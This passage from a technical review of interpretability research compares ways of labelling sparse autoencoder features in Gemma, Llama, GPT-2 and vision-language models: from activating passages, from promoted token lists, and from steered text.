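The labels in the "unrelated" example may be related after all. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also print a third label for this feature, from TokenChange, which centres on the word "general". If the feature does promote "general", then names such as "General Assembly" could connect it to organisations and events, and the explainer would have wrongly inferred the part about self-reflection from a noisy list of tokens. Some of the 13% are probably like this. With only 100 features, the shares are also imprecise, at roughly 32% to 51% for the similar pairs and 8% to 21% for the unrelated ones.

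The comparison covers only labels that passed both of the paper's tests, the matching test and the input test. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A label made from a token list is unlikely to pass this test unless it partly describes the feature's inputs. Only about 21% of the VocabProj labels for Gemma's MLP features passed, so the comparison leaves out most of these features. The activating text and the promoted words presumably have less in common for the omitted features, so the 41% is probably too high for a whole SAE.

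The paper's experiment with dead features suggests that promoted words activate many features, at least in the residual stream. For MLP features, the success rate was only 9%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried about 1,600 prompts on each feature, mostly random combinations of tokens from its own lists. In 423 of the 576 successful cases, the prompt was only the beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token. A test that requires one success in 1,600 tries is easy to pass, and without trying equally many random prompts, it's hard to say how much the lists contributed.

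None of this directly measures agreement with steered-text labels, because VocabProj labels a feature from a list of tokens, not from text the model writes. A token list and steered text can lead to different labels for the same feature.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues give each feature two scores, both of which depend on the 20 tokens that the decoder direction promotes most by the same calculation as in VocabProj. Call this list $\ell$. For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and note the most active token in each. With $T$ for these tokens, the score is the share of them on the list:

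$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

If the most active token is on the list in 37 of 45 passages, the score is 0.82.

For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the next-token probabilities. Let $r$ be the rank of the best-placed token from $\ell$, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

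$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th gets a factor of 0.996. In practice the output score is the probability that steering gives to the best promoted token.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In a sample of 2,600 features from Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2-9B, most scored near zero on one or the other. The "primary" feature mentioned earlier has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

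These two features show why a token list can't replace steered text. The input score measures agreement by counting how often the tokens that activate a feature are also the ones its decoder direction points to. For "primary", the passages and the token list agree almost perfectly, but the steered text repeats "school". For "hair", the token list and the steered text agree, but the passages are about something else. Someone who compared only passages with token lists would call the first feature a success and the second a failure, although the token list predicts the model's writing only for "hair".

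A few features do score high on both, and Arad and colleagues give examples of the text these features produce when amplified. One feature in layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its token list and is most active on such words, with an input score of 0.87. When amplified, it makes the model write about "the lenses of the lenses". Another, for "mission", produces "statement", and one for "have" produces "been". In each case the model writes what usually follows the word, as if the word had just appeared.

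To check that this is a pattern, they measured the pointwise mutual information between the generated tokens and the top listed token in ordinary text. This measure is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. It was consistently higher for features with input scores of at least 0.1, whatever their output scores. Features with a high output score but a low input score averaged below zero, because amplifying them makes the model repeat the top token, and a word seldom follows itself. The measurement used only 100 to 200 pairs of tokens per model.

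Labelling from steered text can mislead when a feature activates on "contact" and helps to complete the phrase "contact lenses". An explainer given a dozen steered texts about lenses will write "lenses" or "eyewear", and a judge given new steered texts will confirm that label. The activation-based label, "the word 'contact'", is closer to the truth, but neither label mentions that the feature helps to complete the phrase.

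### What selecting by output score does for steering

Arad and colleagues proposed the output score to pick features for steering. They counted how many tokens from a feature's list appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 over all features and between 1.1 and 1.4 over features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Keeping only late-layer features raised the average to about 0.8, so the score adds information beyond the layer. But some of the gain follows from the definition, because the output score and the count are both based on the same tokens.

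AxBench is a more independent check, because its judge looks for a concept paired with the feature and not for tokens from the list. For the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the average combined ratings (out of 2) were:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares its filtered features with the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 reported by Wu and colleagues. The filtered features score 1.9 times as high as the paper's own unfiltered features at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scores higher, about 1.07 at both layers.

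The benchmark measures whether steered text contains a concept already assigned to the feature. The score rises when low-output features are removed, so existing labels match the steered text better for the features that remain. For the removed features, existing labels will probably disagree with labels made from steered text.

### Features that are easy to describe from one side only

Paulo and colleagues compared how easily a feature can be described from its activating text and from its effects on the model's output. They measured the first with a score called fuzzing, in which a language model reads a label and several passages with some tokens marked, and decides for each passage whether the marked tokens fit the label. They measured the second with the intervention score. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two scores was slightly negative, so features whose activating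 text is hard to describe tended, if anything, to have effects that are easier to describe.

The "reputation" feature fits this pattern. Its activation-based label scored 0.6 on detection, a related test in which the language model decides whether whole passages would activate the feature. Guessing would score about 0.5. The feature's effect on the output is clear from the words it promotes.

The fuzzing score rates the label written from passages, and the intervention score rates the label written from next-token changes, so the negative correlation between the scores is not evidence that the labels contradict each other. The correlation also disappears at other layers. In early layers, almost every feature has a low intervention score, which leaves little variation to correlate. The correlation is also close to zero at layer 41, the last one, and Paulo and colleagues have no clear explanation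 for that.

### Asking a vision model what it sees in an empty image

The closest thing to a test of amplification labels against activation-based labels comes from vision-language models. These consist of an encoder, which turns an image into vectors, and a language model, which reads the vectors together with a written question. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, using ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, and labelled each feature in three ways.

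For the steering label, they gave the model a plain white image, added the feature's decoder direction at every position in one layer of the encoder, and asked the model to describe the highlighted element in one sentence. The white image serves as a neutral prompt, and black images and random noise worked about equally well. They chose the steering strength using a validation set of 500 features.

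The activation-based label came from the five images that activated the feature most. The explainer saw them either with the inactive patches hidden or with a heatmap over the active ones. For the combined label, the explainer saw the same five images while the feature was amplified.

Four scores rate the labels:

- **Overlap.** A segmentation model marks the parts of an image that fit the label. The score is the area that is both marked and active, divided by the area that is either.
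- **Ranking.** An image generator draws pictures from the label. The score (AUROC) is the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **Activation.** This is how strongly the drawn pictures activate the feature on average.
- **Similarity.** CLIP, a model that places texts and images in the same vector space, measures how close the label is to the active parts of the top images.

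All four concern what activates the feature. They show how well a label obtained by amplification predicts the inputs, which makes this a study of agreement and not of effects. With the inactive patches hidden, the results were:

| Encoder and layer | Label | Overlap | Ranking | Activation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| | Top images | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
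| | Combined | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| InternVL3, middle | Steering | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
| | Top images | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.199 |
| | Combined | 0.228 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.199 |
| Gemma 3, three-quarters depth | Steering | 0.204 | 0.773 | 1.473 | 0.182 |
| | Top images | 0.194 | 0.782 | 1.453 | 0.188 |
| | Combined | 0.196 | 0.810 | 1.691 | 0.190 |

Steering labels mostly score lower than labels from top images, slightly on overlap and by more on ranking. Heatmaps widen the gap for Gemma, raising the top-image labels' ranking score to 0.791 in the middle layer and 0.857 in the later one. The combined label does best on ranking and activation everywhere, but steering labels have the best overlap in the later layer, so Ferrando and colleagues' claim that the combined label does best on every metric isn't quite true there.

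Two controls on 1,000 Gemma features show that the steering labels depend on the feature. One replaces the decoder direction with a random vector of the same length, and the other with the direction of another feature:

| Direction added | Overlap | Ranking | Activation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Random vector | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
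| Another feature's | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

The activation score is the most informative of the four because it separates real from random directions by a factor of more than 40. The similarity score hardly separates them at all, so differences of 0.004 in it between labelling methods mean little.

Random directions did much better in the experiments by Danilov and colleagues, where they only had to have a consistent effect. Here a label has to predict which images activate the feature, and there is no reason to expect that from a description of what amplifying a random direction does.

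The explainer can still hallucinate. Given a white image and no steering, the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 described a blank white space, but the 27-billion version, which wrote the labels in the main experiments, described a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". If steering with a feature has too little effect, its label may therefore describe something the explainer made up. Even so, steering labels from larger language models scored better on average.

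### Where the two kinds of vision label part ways

Ferrando and colleagues used an embedding model to measure how similar each feature's steering label was to its top-image label. They then kept only the features whose similarity was above a threshold, which they raised step by step. As the threshold rose, the top-image labels scored better on ranking and activation in both encoders. Agreement between the two methods can therefore serve as a sign of a good label when there is no time to test it. Some features may have both agreeing labels and high scores because they are easy to describe, but the filter is just as useful in that case.

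They also read the labels of the 300 features for which the two methods differed most in overlap. The steering label often described a background when the label from the top images described an animal. One feature was labelled "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from its top images, while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries. The combined label was "Flowering tree branch". Birds sit on branches in many photographs, so the explainer had named the bird, the most noticeable thing in the pictures.

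For Gemma with heatmaps, this happened for 125 of the 300 features (41.7%, although the paper gives 47.7%). Steering's count of zero means little, because the tally appears to start from features that steering had described as background. Amplifying the feature while showing the heatmaps only reduced the count to 116. Hiding the inactive patches reduced it to 23 for the top images alone and 12 for the combined method. Changing how the images are shown therefore seems to fix most of this error without any steering.

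Ferrando and colleagues used a vote of the four metrics to pick the best of the three labels for each feature. The combined label won most often, and the labels from steering and from top images won about equally often. Steering labels are worse on average but better for many individual features. Many of the labels for simple visual properties, such as textures and repeating patterns, also came from steering.

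How far this carries over to text is uncertain. The language model half of a vision-language model has learned to interpret the encoder's vectors as descriptions of a picture, so it can already put an added direction into words. This makes the method closer to self-explanation than to steered text. In a text-only model, a feature's meaning has to be inferred from how it changes what the model writes, and that evidence can be indirect, as with the "contact" feature.

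### Three readings of a disagreement

When a feature's activation-based label and steered-text label clearly differ, the feature may have two roles, and both labels may be right. The 23% of complementary pairs, the near-absence of features with two high scores, and the "contact" and "mission" examples are good evidence for this from language models. The case is strongest for late layers, where high output scores are common.

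Alternatively, the activation-based label may be too narrow or wrong. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top passages led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Passages from the feature's whole activation range led to a broader label that also covers "buff" and "Buffy". The narrow label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the broad one scored 0.95 and 0.93. For another feature, the top passages gave the better label, about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. The wider sample gave a label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 and 0.54. In the vision study, some labels obtained by amplification predicted the activating regions better than the labels written from those regions.

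It's also possible that the steered text is an artefact, and the feature never has this effect at the strengths it reaches in ordinary use. Steering along random directions can produce themes too. In Qwen, the theme of the disclaimer feature's texts changed with steering strength, and most of the texts became incoherent.

Two experiments would help to tell these apart. The first is to apply the input test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use to the steered-text label. The second is to remove the feature on passages where it is naturally active and measure whether words related to the steered theme become less likely.

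| Sentences about the steered theme activate the feature | Removing the feature makes the theme less likely | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One concept, and the activation-based label is too narrow or wrong |
| No | Yes | Two roles |
| No | No | Artefact of the strength |
| Yes | No | The feature detects the theme, and other features do most of the promoting |

The second row shows the result one would expect for the "contact" feature. Sentences about spectacles shouldn't activate it, but removing it right after the word "contact" should make "lenses" less likely.

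A "no" in the removal column is weaker evidence than a "yes", because other features may carry the same concept. Measuring probabilities instead of reading generated text makes small effects easier to see. It also helps to raise the feature on neutral prompts from zero to its normal peak, then to two and five times the peak, and track the probability of the theme's words. If those words become more likely at the normal peak and keep rising beyond it, the theme is unlikely to be an artefact. If nothing happens until ten times the peak, the theme is suspect, though Templeton and colleagues usually had to exceed the natural range before the generated text changed in an interesting way.

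Before any of these, the easiest check is to write the activation-based label again from a different sample of passages. If the new label differs from the old one as much as the steered-text label does, the disagreement between the two methods is weak evidence about the feature.

### When a combined label is better

In most settings of the matching test, joining finished labels did slightly better than giving the explainer all the evidence at once, but the input test gives a very different result. These are the percentages of labels that passed it in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments:

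| Features | Activating passages only | All evidence, one label | Three labels joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP SAE | 56.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 |
| GPT-2 small, residual-stream SAE | 44.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE | 39.7 | 50.2 | 24.4 |

Token lists helped the explainer describe what activates the feature, even though alone they passed this test for only 6% to 25% of these features. Perhaps the promoted words help the explainer choose among several patterns in the passages, as amplification did for the flowering branch. Joining the finished labels gave worse results, probably because Gemini writes only five activating sentences in total. If some of them are based on the parts of the label that describe the output, fewer are left to match what the feature responds to.

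The explainer should see the evidence about a feature's inputs and outputs together, but the label should describe them separately. The prompt that Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote for pooled evidence asks what triggers the feature and what it does once triggered, and lets the explainer connect the two if they are related. In that form, the label for the "contact" feature becomes "active on the word 'contact'; promotes words that complete a phrase with it, such as 'lenses'". Readers can use the first half for detection and the second for steering.

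A two-part label is most useful when the two labels complement each other, because either one alone would mislead. When they are similar, one is enough. When one is more general, the narrower label is the safer guide to what activates the feature, and the broader label is the safer guide to what it promotes. When they seem unrelated, combining them hides the mismatch, and the feature needs either the experiments above or a note that its label is in doubt.

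Some features shouldn't get an output half in their label. Amplifying many early-layer features produces nothing recognisable until the text breaks down, and an explainer that has to describe the output anyway will make something up. The output score can screen for these features. Arad and colleagues report that it takes about six seconds per feature on one A40 graphics card, which is a little over a day for an SAE with 16,384 features. A low score doesn't prove that a feature has no effect, because the score counts only the 20 promoted tokens after a single prompt and doesn't measure changes of tone or format. But when the score is near zero and the steered texts show no theme either, "no clear effect on the output" is the better label.
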